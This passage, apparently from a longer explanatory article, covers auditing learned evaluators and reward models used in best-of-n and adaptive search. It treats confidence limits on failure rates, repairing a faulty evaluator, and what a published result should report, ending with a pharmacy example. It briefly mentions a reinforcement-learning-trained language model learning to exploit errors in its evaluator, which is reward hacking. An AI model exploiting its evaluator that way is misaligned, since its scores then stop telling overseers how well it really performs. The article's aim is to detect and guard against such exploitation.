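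These results apply to audits that can obtain thousands of true evaluations. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so even the 2% plan needed about 6,000 true evaluations. Larger reward models can provide that many, but human experts rarely can. The experiments also covered only one pairing of language model and reward model, with two or three runs per plan.

Audit results that influence training can't also serve as the final check, which is why Wang and colleagues used separate judges. Someone who can get 500 expert labels could use 400 during training and reserve 100 for the finished model's answers to new prompts.

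### With adaptive search, one round is a whole run

In best-of-n, each prompt gives a new pool and a new winner, so 59 winners are easy to produce. An adaptive search might score 10,000 candidates to produce one winner, and those candidates aren't independent, because errors carry over from one to the next. Testing the 59 best candidates from one run is therefore good evidence about that run but very weak evidence about the next.

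To estimate how often the search procedure fails, the user has to repeat the whole run with a new random seed, and usually a new task, and test each final winner. Few people can do the 59 runs without a failure that would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 5%. Five runs without a failure give an upper limit of 45%, ten give 26% and twenty give 14%. A single successful run gives a limit of 95%, which is almost no information about the failure rate.

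Often the user cares about the product rather than the procedure that made it. If the search produced one molecule, the user can measure it. If reinforcement learning produced one language model, the user can freeze it and audit its answers to 59 or 299 new prompts. The result applies only to that model, because another model trained the same way might have learned to exploit a different error, just as Ma and Zhao's ten linear surrogates differed widely.

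A failed audit shows where to repair the evaluator. Ma and Zhao took a perfect surrogate, raised some of its predictions by twice the tolerance, and then corrected them one by one with true values. When they started with the highest predictions, the surrogate passed an audit again after 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting candidates at random still hadn't worked after 6,400 corrections. The repaired evaluator needs a new audit with new winners, because it has already been corrected with the true values of the old ones.

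### What to report

Anyone who publishes a result from such a search should give readers enough to judge it:

- **How hard the search was.** For best-of-n this is n. For adaptive search it is the number of scored candidates, including those in abandoned runs.
- **The winner's score**, with the corrected estimate if there is one.
- **The winner's true evaluation**, and how many other candidates got one. If nobody tested the winner, the report should say so.
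- **The audit's date and scope**, meaning the versions of the evaluator and generator, the kind of prompts, the pool size, the tolerance, the number of winners tested and the number that failed.

For example, a report on an answering system for a pharmacy might read: "We drew 100 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. The answer shown here scored 8.1, and a pharmacist graded it 7. In an audit on 14 September 2026, pharmacists graded the winners for 124 random customer questions. Two of the grades were more than 1 point below the evaluator's scores, so the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence." A hospital that wants to use the same evaluator on doctors' questions, or with 1,000 answers per question, can see from this report that it needs its own audit.
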